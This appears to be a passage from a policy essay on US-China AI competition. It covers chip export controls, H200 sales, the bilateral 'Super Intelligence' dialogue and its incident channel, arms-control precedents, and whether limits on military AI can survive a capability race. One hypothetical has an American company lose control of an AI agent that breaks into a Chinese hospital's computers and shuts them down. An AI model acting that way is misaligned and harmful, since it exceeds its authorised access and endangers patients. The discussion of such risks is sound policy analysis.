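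A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power fell outside the export rules because the customer received no chips or software, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

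Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same applies to data centres that serve companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or about 750 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same figure from TechCrunch.

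A company with 750 chips can do serious research but can't compete at the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The same run would take about five months on 750 comparable chips. The largest American data centres have hundreds of times as many chips. A Chinese company can't avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten connected data centres, because the rule counts linked sites together.

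The rule exempts the recommendation software that online shops and social media companies use, which suggests Washington is more worried about frontier models than about Chinese AI in general. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The department now says renting the restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past deals contestable.

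The controls cost American companies sales and irritate friendly governments, so Washington evidently cares about what they achieve. They are meant to keep the United States ahead and make China fall behind, without offering China American restraint in return for its own. Domestic politics may have affected the timing, since the rule came out amid publicity about chips reaching China illegally and predictions of close scrutiny by Congress. WilmerHale also sees a split between US agencies in the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written a Commerce Department rule.

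### Why Washington sells China the H200

Despite these controls, Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government receiving 25 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia had unveiled the chip two years earlier and had since released better ones. But by the measure above, it was more than six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on exports to China. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times.

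Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given one reason for such sales in July 2025, saying the United States should sell China enough chips to make its developers dependent on American technology. If that works, Chinese companies will have less reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and Washington will keep the power to cut off supplies. Critics reply that the chips help Chinese companies train better models in the meantime. Both sides want the United States to lead but disagree about whether selling or withholding older chips would preserve the lead for longer.

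The government's share of the revenue suggests that money mattered too. Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI, but a government that fully believed this would probably not risk strengthening China's AI companies for a quarter of the proceeds. Washington may think the H200 is too weak to let China catch up. Either way, by allowing the sales, it has accepted some risk to its lead in return for other benefits.

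### China's drive for self-reliance

The Chinese government has responded to the controls mainly by trying to do without American chips. In 2024 a state investment fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. At a Communist Party Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI and for mastery of high-end chips and basic software. In October 2025 the party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Reuters reported the following month that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

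Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) argue that further American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. This argument suits China's interest in discouraging new curbs, but Chinese purchases offer it some support. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they built up their own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

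Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which suggests that Beijing will accept slower AI progress now to avoid relying on a supplier that could cut it off. If Beijing cared only about having the best models next year, it would want its companies to buy every H200 they could. Another possible explanation is that the companies did not need the H200 while they could rent better chips in Malaysia. A rise in orders now that Washington has restricted renting would support that explanation.

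Much of China's national AI planning concerns using AI rather than racing to build the most capable model. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers industry, science, health care and public services. It aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet those targets with good, cheap models that are not the world's best.

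Xi has often paired his support for AI with calls for human control. In the summer of 2026 he said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He repeated the demand for human control at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. In none of these statements did he say how powerful a model may be. A government can insist that people be able to shut down an AI system and still want that system to be the best in the world.

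### Does Beijing want to lead or to catch up?

The most famous statement of China's AI ambitions, in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, is ambiguous. It set the goal of China becoming a *zhuyao* world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Translators have rendered *zhuyao* as both "primary" and "major", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "the primary centre" from "a major centre". Depending on the translation, people can quote the plan as evidence that China seeks supremacy or that it seeks parity.

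In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes the idea of a race. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence to dominate the world, and worries that American talk of such a race could help bring it about. China's emphasis on practical uses of AI fits his argument, as does its apparent willingness to go without some foreign chips. A government that expected the contest to end in a few years would find it hard to give them up.

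Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals for AI than the national plans do. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The government may not share that goal, but it has great power over these companies and has not stopped them from pursuing it. Beijing could also hide a race for superintelligence behind plans for AI in factories and hospitals, although state funding and orders to companies would make this harder.

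Dodge and Hochberg have no doubt that the contest is real. They argue that Beijing wants to change the world order, that AI would help it do so, and that Beijing favours international limits because it is behind and intends to cheat. They want the United States to restrict China's access to technology and go "as quickly as possible". They are right that the country in second place could gain from a pause it did not obey. But their theory is hard to disprove, because they would take China's refusal of limits as a sign of ambition and its request for limits as a trick.

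Xi said at the White House that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another" and not a fight that one side has to lose, the Los Angeles Times reports. In July he had said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed a shared community for open-source AI that would offer poorer countries an alternative to costly Western systems. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, most of them in the global South, according to Asia Times.

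A government that only wants parity could make these statements, but so could one that is behind and wants to lead. A country in second place has good reason to praise shared progress and try to win customers for its models. China's statements might be more informative if it were ahead, because it would then have to decide whether to share its lead.

The dispute matters for a limit on frontier AI, though perhaps less than it first appears. In the earlier model, setting A, the advantage of being alone in front, to 0 represents a government that wants only parity. The other invented numbers for frontier AI are a benefit B of 8, a danger of 6 whether one side or both go ahead, and a loss L of 10 from being behind. Even this government would refuse a limit, because both sides going ahead is worth 2 to it (8 minus 6) and mutual restraint is worth 0.

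If the danger is 12 instead of 6, both kinds of government would prefer a limit, because each gets −4 if both go ahead. But a government that seeks supremacy, with an A of 10, would get 6 from leading alone, so it would be tempted to cheat. A government that seeks parity would get −4 from leading alone, so it would only need to trust that its rival was holding back. Americans who misjudged which kind of government China has could either sign a deal that China would break or reject one that it would keep.

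### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

In 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue on AI. The two governments had not held official talks devoted to AI since May 2024, a gap that Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian calls "remarkable" given how fast AI was developing (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Xiao, much like Bessent, wants practical cooperation alongside competition. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan in May, according to the South China Morning Post (2026), and Bessent led the American side when talks began in September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, describes them as the first talks of Trump's second term to deal exclusively with AI.

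After the September summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed a communication mechanism and a November dialogue, CBS News reports. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry said only that it "respects" the American phrase, according to Global Times.

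Bessent gave more details in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also wanted them to warn each other directly about serious incidents to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This agenda sets no limit on how capable a model may be, how much computing power a company may use to train it or how fast either country may develop AI.

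The incident channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and shuts them down. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington could prevent that, and sending one would not require either country to slow its AI programme. But Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had attacked the hospital deliberately could also claim it was an accident.

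Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear what counts as an incident, and the experts VOA interviewed had different suggestions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI. A low threshold would catch problems early but would also require companies and governments to reveal more about their systems.

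The governments often would not know what to report. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no federal law requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and Chinese companies do not supply the necessary information either. The main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more power over its companies, but it divides the work between several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of its best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

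Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses an often-cited precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. These centres work around the clock and have sent notifications required by treaties, about missile tests and other matters, so officers on both sides knew what to report and when. The AI channel has no such treaty. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies, a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

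Whether the November round took place depends on what counts as a round. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides were due to settle the details of the incident channel that day, according to Daily Sabah. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published the channel's terms. Officials may have met privately, or the presidents' conversation may have replaced a formal meeting.

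The dialogue is good evidence that both governments want to avoid an accidental crisis, a goal that benefits each of them regardless of which leads in AI. It does little to show that they want restraint in developing the most capable systems. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

### Signs of interest in slower progress

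Trump has sounded less hostile to regulation since Shenzhen. Before the September summit he wrote that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). In November he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and said they both wanted "moderate regulations". He added that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. That condition would allow safety tests that cost companies little, but it probably rules out a cap on the capability of the best models, since much of the value of American AI companies depends on those models getting better.

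The change in tone may still matter. A president who wants rules that require little sacrifice might later accept more demanding ones if he came to think the danger was greater, whereas a president who sees any rule as a victory for China cannot negotiate about frontier AI. But it remains unclear what the guardrails would be, and on the day he met Xi, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not let anyone "control or stifle" AI.

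Some Chinese researchers have proposed conditions under which development should stop. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It uses tests to sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with monitoring, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

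The framework bases the decision to pause on what a model can do, regardless of whether rivals have paused, so a company that followed it might have to pause while its American competitors continued. This makes it a stronger commitment than a promise to slow down together, but it is voluntary, and the Chinese government has not adopted it as a rule for all developers. It shows that people close to the state have thought about when to stop, but it does not show that Xi would order a company to stop while China was behind.

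Chinese officials are considering a different restriction, which would limit the release of the most advanced models. Delo reports that the internet regulator and the state planning agency have sent representatives to AI laboratories to discuss it. Such a limit could keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals and remove one obstacle to an agreement on biological misuse. It would not necessarily slow the training of the next model, and it might help Chinese companies keep their best ideas from American rivals.

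## Other explanations of the pattern

The United States and China have both promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launch, and neither has accepted a limit on its best models. This pattern would make sense if governments judged each issue by its stakes. It would also make sense if they signed only promises that didn't require them to give anything up, if they cared mainly about where the rules were written, or if their answer depended on which president or department was speaking. These explanations are easiest to tell apart when only one thing changes, such as the president or the forum, and a few cases come close to that.

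### Promises that cost nothing

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom criticised what they called the managerial school. Its members had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though violators are seldom punished. They concluded that enforcement matters little, and that states mostly break rules when the rules are unclear or the states lack the means to comply. Downs and his co-authors replied that states choose which treaties to sign. If states mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway, compliance will be high, but that doesn't show they would comply with a more demanding treaty.

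They called a treaty deeper the further it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger punishment. Suppose two armies each plan to buy 1,000 loitering munitions. Both would respect a cap of 1,000 even without inspectors. If the cap were 900, a cheater would gain 100 munitions, which might not be worth the scandal. If the cap were zero, a cheater with 1,000 munitions would face an opponent with none. Ten years of perfect compliance with the cap of 1,000 would therefore be no reason to expect compliance with a cap of zero.

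If this argument applies to AI, governments will likely promise human control of nuclear launch but give up nothing they want. Under the issue-based account, a government would give up something useful if its rival did the same, provided the issue was an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma with good enforcement. Telling the two accounts apart would require a case in which a government scrapped a weapon it valued, or admitted inspectors, because its rival had agreed to do the same. No AI agreement between the United States and China had led to such a case by the end of November 2026.

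A pledge that requires no sacrifice reveals little about a government's preferences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to make sacrifices for mutual restraint. If both kinds of government would sign an undemanding pledge 90 per cent of the time, a signature leaves the odds even. Now suppose a willing government would sign a demanding pledge half the time, and an unwilling one only 5 per cent of the time. If the government signs this pledge, the observer should be about 91 per cent confident that it is willing.

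Governments do sometimes agree to give up weapons they want. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. This is consistent with the argument of Downs and his co-authors, who claimed only that deep agreements need enforcement.

Governments don't always sign undemanding agreements either. The United States and China both declined to sign the non-binding A Coruña principles, as Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reports.

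Shallow agreements can also lead to deeper ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no country to cut its emissions. Two years later, many of the same governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. The trade restrictions were a form of enforcement, so the case also supports Downs and his co-authors. If talks between the United States and China follow the same course, the promises of 2024 and 2026 will prove more useful than they now look.

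### Lasers and landmines

Two weapons bans from the 1990s suggest that states are more likely to accept a limit when they have less to give up. All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, although the United States did so only in 2009. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids states to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines and requires them to destroy the ones they have. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined it.

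The laser ban required some sacrifice, but few armies depended on blinding lasers. China had one on sale in 1995, and that autumn the Pentagon cancelled one designed to be mounted on a rifle. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer such weapons, but not to make or store them, and it allows lasers with other purposes even if these sometimes blind soldiers by accident.

Mines were already part of many war plans. In 1997 the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where it relied on mines to slow a North Korean invasion, and another for anti-personnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines. The other negotiators refused, and President Bill Clinton did not sign the mine ban treaty.

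The costless-agreement argument explains this contrast well, but so does the issue-based account, because mines were more useful than blinding lasers. The negotiating forum could also explain it. The laser protocol was negotiated in the CCW, whereas Canada and other supporters of a mine ban had left the CCW to escape its consensus rule.

The CCW's rules on mines help distinguish between these explanations. In 1996 its parties agreed not to use anti-personnel mines that ordinary metal detectors cannot find. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted this limit. The rule placed a burden on China, which had undetectable mines, though China used a clause that allowed nine years to comply. These governments were therefore willing to accept a moderate burden in the CCW while refusing a total ban elsewhere.

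The major powers showed a similar preference over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India supported a draft CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Dozens of other countries rejected it as too weak, since many of them had already joined a much stricter treaty outside the CCW. So having a veto did not lead the major powers to oppose every new rule, but the rule they supported mainly affected old weapons.

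The recent history of the mine treaty is better evidence that stakes matter. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012. In 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave. The danger of being without mines if Russia attacked had grown, while the treaty, its legal form and its lack of a veto had stayed the same. Britain and France, which do not border Russia, stayed in.

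This also shows that what a government gives up by limiting a weapon can change over time. A government might accept a limit on autonomous weapons in a quiet decade and reject it before a war, as in the careful testing example with invented numbers. An observer who saw only the quiet decade could easily mistake a promise that required little sacrifice for a lasting preference.

A country's UN vote on such a treaty is weak evidence of whether it would join. In December 2025, according to the UN, the General Assembly passed a resolution promoting the mine treaty by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. Only Russia voted against it, although several other major powers have not joined the treaty.

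### The forum and the legal form

The United States has supported human control of nuclear weapons in its own policy and in a joint statement with China, but it opposed resolution 80/23 on the subject at the UN. This suggests that a government's position depends on the forum as well as on its view of the issue.

The US government gave the forum as a reason for its 2025 vote on the general resolution on military AI. It told the First Committee that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It called the UN's involvement a violation of national sovereignty, but said it welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries on the subject.

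Its conduct since then has mostly matched this. *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2 despite strong American objections. The United States also stayed away from a three-day UN exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). In September, however, it proposed the AI incident channel with China. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, cited that proposal as a sign that major powers increasingly share concerns about military AI, according to *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* (dpa-AFX).

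A government can have good reasons to prefer a bilateral deal. The United States has one vote in the General Assembly and no veto, so it cannot stop other countries from adding new demands each year. If it makes promises there and China abstains, it gets nothing from China in return. In bilateral talks, it can make a concession in exchange for one from the rival it worries about most. These reasons partly depend on the stakes, since a government that had nothing to lose from a rule would care less about who could rewrite it.

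But hostility to the UN does not explain everything the US government did in 2025. In the same statement that rejected UN control of AI, it joined the consensus on a resolution about computer security and accepted the UN's new permanent forum on that subject, though it objected to references to gender and development goals. It also did not vote against the mine treaty resolution, which urged every country to join a binding ban, yet it opposed the resolution on military AI, which asked mainly for a meeting. All three were UN resolutions, so something about AI must have mattered as well.

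The forum account also has trouble explaining the refusal to sign the principles in A Coruña, because that summit was outside the UN. Washington might have disliked any talks among many governments, of which those at the UN are only the most prominent, while being more open to talks with a single rival.

Russia has long argued about which forum should handle autonomous weapons. In November 2025 it told the First Committee that the CCW was the "sole optimal setting" for them, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). Britain, speaking for itself and 14 other countries, also said that any negotiations had to take place in the CCW. But when the CCW met a year later, Russia resisted negotiations there too. Its objection to other forums may therefore have been mainly a way to keep its veto.

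Russia is also willing to use the UN for other AI issues. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft on AI and development in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, warns against a few states or companies monopolising it, and explicitly excludes military uses. Russia could gain from a rule that spread technology in which it lags and could lose from one that limited its weapons, so in this case what it stands to gain or lose explains its position much better than the choice of forum does.

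Three votes by the full Assembly on 1 December 2025, all on non-binding resolutions about military AI, provide a cleaner comparison. Britain and France voted against the resolution on nuclear command but neither voted against nor abstained on the other two. China abstained on nuclear command and on autonomous weapons, but not on military AI in general. These three governments therefore treated the issues differently on the same day, though the resolutions varied in how much they demanded, which could account for part of the difference. The United States and Russia opposed all three resolutions, so their votes that day show no difference between issues.

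A proper test of the forum account would offer Washington the same limit in two forums. Suppose Beijing proposed a written agreement that a person must approve every target an AI weapon attacks. If Washington accepted it from China but rejected identical wording at the UN, the forum would explain the difference. If Washington rejected both, its objection would be to the limit itself. The promises about nuclear launch come closest to this test, but resolution 80/23 demanded more than the joint statement with China did.

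### A change of president

In October 2024, the United States was one of 22 countries that submitted a draft resolution on military AI to the First Committee. A year later it voted against the successor resolution, which it said risked creating a "global governance regime". Britain, France and the other 2024 sponsors did not vote against it.

| Year | First Committee vote | Main new request | United States |
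|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions | A UN report on states' views | Sponsored it and voted in favour |
| 2025 | 163 or 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions | Three days of informal exchanges | Voted against |
| 2026 | 171 in favour | A "structured dialogue" | Unclear |

Of the two figures for 2025, 163 comes from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) and 166 from the Arms Control Association. The full Assembly then passed the resolution by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. The 2026 result comes from *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website.

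The resolution required very little in either year. The 2024 draft, UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirmed that international law applies to military AI and encouraged governments to exchange views and voluntarily help each other. It proposed no limits on weapons and left autonomous weapons to the CCW, but it asked the UN to catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals", meaning suggested rules. The 2025 resolution asked governments to meet and discuss those proposals.

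A defender of the American reversal could say that a catalogue of proposed rules, followed by a meeting to discuss them, began a process that might end in a treaty. That fits the American warning about where the resolution might lead. The separate votes on its paragraphs also suggest that its overall direction mattered more than its wording. Delegations voted on 14 paragraphs in the First Committee in 2025, and no paragraph drew more than four votes against, while five countries opposed the whole resolution.

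None of the other 21 sponsors opposed the new version or abstained in the Assembly, which suggests that the small change in the text was not the main reason for the US shift. The comparison is imperfect because none of them leads the world in AI, but Britain and France have nuclear weapons and large arms industries. The change from Joe Biden to Donald Trump explains the shift much better than any change in what the United States stood to lose from a three-day meeting.

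American policy has changed less on more important questions. The first Trump administration rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons, the Biden administration resisted binding rules in 2021, and the second Trump administration did the same in 2026. Biden and Trump both promised human control of nuclear launch. Both also restricted China's access to advanced chips, although Trump departed from that policy when he decided to allow sales of the H200 to China.

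American policy on landmines has followed a similar course. In 2014 Barack Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. Trump dropped that limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. The choice of president affected how closely the United States followed the treaty, which none of the three joined, but all three kept mines for Korea.

Presidents therefore seem to matter most where the stakes are low, because a new one can reverse a vote on a meeting without asking the armed forces to give up anything. This may also explain why the US government's preferences have become harder to infer from its votes. 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the First Committee passed a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. Governments had adopted the resolution without a vote every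 year from 2022 to 2025. When an administration often opposes resolutions that almost everyone else accepts, its opposition to one about AI is weaker evidence of its views on AI.

A change of president cannot explain China's conduct. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and in that time it has moved from general doubts about autonomous weapons to supporting a ban on a very narrow class of them. It has also taken different positions on different issues in the same year.

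The next American president will provide a better test. If a Democrat or a different kind of Republican again sponsors resolutions on military AI but still refuses binding limits on autonomous weapons, the change of administration will have affected only the diplomacy. If the new president accepts such limits while the country's rivals and the technology are much the same, the earlier refusal will have reflected the preferences of particular administrations rather than an American preference.

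### Departments that disagree

A government is made up of departments that want different things, so it may not have a single preference ranking as a person would. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that a government's actions often result from bargaining between officials, and may not be what any of them would have chosen alone.

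Such bargaining can leave a government without a consistent ranking of its options. For example, three departments might have to choose between a bilateral deal with China, a vague UN declaration, and no agreement.

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Bilateral deal | No agreement | UN declaration |
| State | UN declaration | Bilateral deal | No agreement |
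| Pentagon | No agreement | UN declaration | Bilateral deal |

Two of the three departments prefer the bilateral deal to no agreement, and two prefer the UN declaration to the bilateral deal. But two prefer no agreement to the UN declaration. Each option loses to one of the others, so the result depends on which two the president compares last. The rankings are invented, and departments do not settle policy by majority vote, but the same problem can arise whenever officials compare options two at a time. An outsider would think the government had changed its mind, even though every department's preferences had stayed the same.

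There is some evidence of real divisions in Washington. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Lutnick have differed over chip restrictions, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a rule that would normally have come from Lutnick's Commerce Department. Bessent's account of Shenzhen fits the Pentagon's targeting doctrine if he meant only the launch of major operations. If he meant every military decision, he had promised something the Pentagon was not planning for.

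The armed forces have prevailed in such disputes before. In 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed signing the Mine Ban Treaty without an exception for Korea, and President Clinton sided with them. But 15 retired American commanders had urged him in an open letter the year before to support a ban. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

Much less is known about divisions in Beijing. The diplomats' call for a ban and the air force's drone swarm contest came on the same day in 2018. The diplomats and the air force may not have coordinated, or they may have seen no conflict because the ban would not have covered most swarms. More recently, the internet regulator and the state planning agency have discussed limiting the release of advanced models, while companies such as Alibaba have pursued superintelligence.

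Older incidents suggest that the Chinese military does not always tell civilian officials what it is doing. In January 2007 it destroyed one of China's own satellites with a missile, and the foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm the test. Four years later it first flew a new stealth fighter during a visit by the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, who said that China's civilian leaders had seemed surprised. Xi has since tightened his control over the military, so these incidents are weak evidence about the present, but they are still a reason to be cautious about treating a diplomat's statement in Geneva as a promise by the military.

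If departments were the main cause, a government would take contradictory positions on the same issue at the same time, and its position would change when a different department took charge. The Treasury now leads AI talks with China, whereas White House and State Department officials led them in 2024. But the president also changed, so it is hard to separate his influence from the department's. The evidence would be clearer if the talks moved from the Treasury to the Pentagon while Trump remained in office. The revised Directive 3000.09 may also help, since it will show whether the Pentagon treats Bessent's account of Shenzhen as an instruction.

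Divisions between government departments matter less where every department has the same goal. No American department is known to want software to launch nuclear weapons, and the dispute over chips is about how to stay ahead of China. Divisions could matter more for autonomous weapons, because diplomats would get the credit for a treaty while the armed forces would have to give up the weapons.

### The evidence by issue

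In the table, "fits" means that the evidence is consistent with an account, which does not rule out the others.

| Issue | Stakes of the issue | Costless promises | Forum and legal form | Administration | Divided government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Fits: governments attach no conditions to their pledges | Fits equally well | Strong: Washington agreed with Beijing but voted no at the UN, though on broader wording | Weak: Biden and Trump made the same promise | Weak: no known dissent |
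| Autonomous weapons | Fits: governments resist limits on weapons they expect to use | Fits: nobody has given up a useful weapon | Mixed: Washington was milder in the CCW than in New York, but resisted binding rules in both | Weak on a treaty, stronger on UN votes | Some: diplomats and armed forces have sent different signals in both countries |
| General rules for military AI | Weak: the US reversal followed little change in the stakes | Weak: Washington and Beijing both refused a cheap declaration | Mixed: Washington sponsored a UN text in 2024 and refused a non-UN one in 2026 | Strong: the US position reversed after the presidency changed | Little known |
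| Biological misuse | Mixed: both governments fear terrorists, but safeguards could cost them different amounts | Fits: they have agreed on no joint limit | Some: Washington is open to talks with Beijing but questions binding verification in Geneva | Weak: Washington resisted binding verification in 2001 and 2026 | Little known |
| Frontier AI | Fits: both governments put progress ahead of a cap | Fits: their dialogue sets no limit on models | Weak: no forum has produced a limit | Weak on the aim of leading, stronger on chip sales | Some: American departments differ over how to keep the lead |

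## Whether narrow limits can stand while the capability race continues

If Washington and Beijing sincerely want people to control nuclear launches and major military operations but also want to build the best models, the two aims could conflict. Better models change what armies can do and how fast they must act, so a limit on use might fail even if neither government meant to break it. The conflict would matter less if both governments also came to prefer a limit on frontier AI. Several researchers have tried to work out what that would take.

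### How the race can undo a limit

The Pentagon buys frontier AI from the same companies that sell it to everyone else. In 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Patell and Guest, *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect information from across the armed forces so that commanders can decide faster. The plan uses AI mainly to interpret the incoming data. One of the plan's five priorities is to bring in nuclear command and control, so a model bought for ordinary planning could end up informing a nuclear decision.

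It is also hard to improve only the harmless abilities of a general-purpose model. Patell and Guest point out that dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, and that developers would then have to remove or suppress them. Even a model without such abilities could help scientists invent a technology with military uses.

Better models can also make human supervision look like a nuisance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software recommends 10,000 targets and 20 per cent of them are wrong. An officer who catches half of the mistakes but also rejects 2 per cent of the sound recommendations stops 1,000 mistaken attacks and 160 sound ones. If a new model is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same officer stops 50 mistaken attacks and 198 sound ones, so about 80 per cent of the officer's vetoes are errors. A commander in a hurry would be tempted to remove the officer,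 even though one of those 50 mistaken attacks might have hit a hospital.

The AI race could even undermine promises about nuclear launch if one country gains a large lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that AI might locate a rival's missiles and submarines, and that swarms of drones might destroy its command posts. Those threats would add to the same fear of a first strike that led the Soviet Union to build its Perimeter system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

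Disarming a nuclear power would be extremely difficult, though. If a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is still about an 87 per cent chance that at least one survives. The attacker's odds would be better if one failure, such as a broken communications network, could disable many warheads at once. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if the attacker had superintelligent AI. But they add that the mere fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to launch in a crisis.

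### Why a limit on use might hold anyway

Ordering a nuclear launch and training a model are separate acts, so a government can keep AI out of the first without limiting the second. It can require two officers with codes to carry out a launch, and build the system without any electronic link that would let software do it. Two countries could both adopt these limits without revealing how they train their models or how many chips they have.

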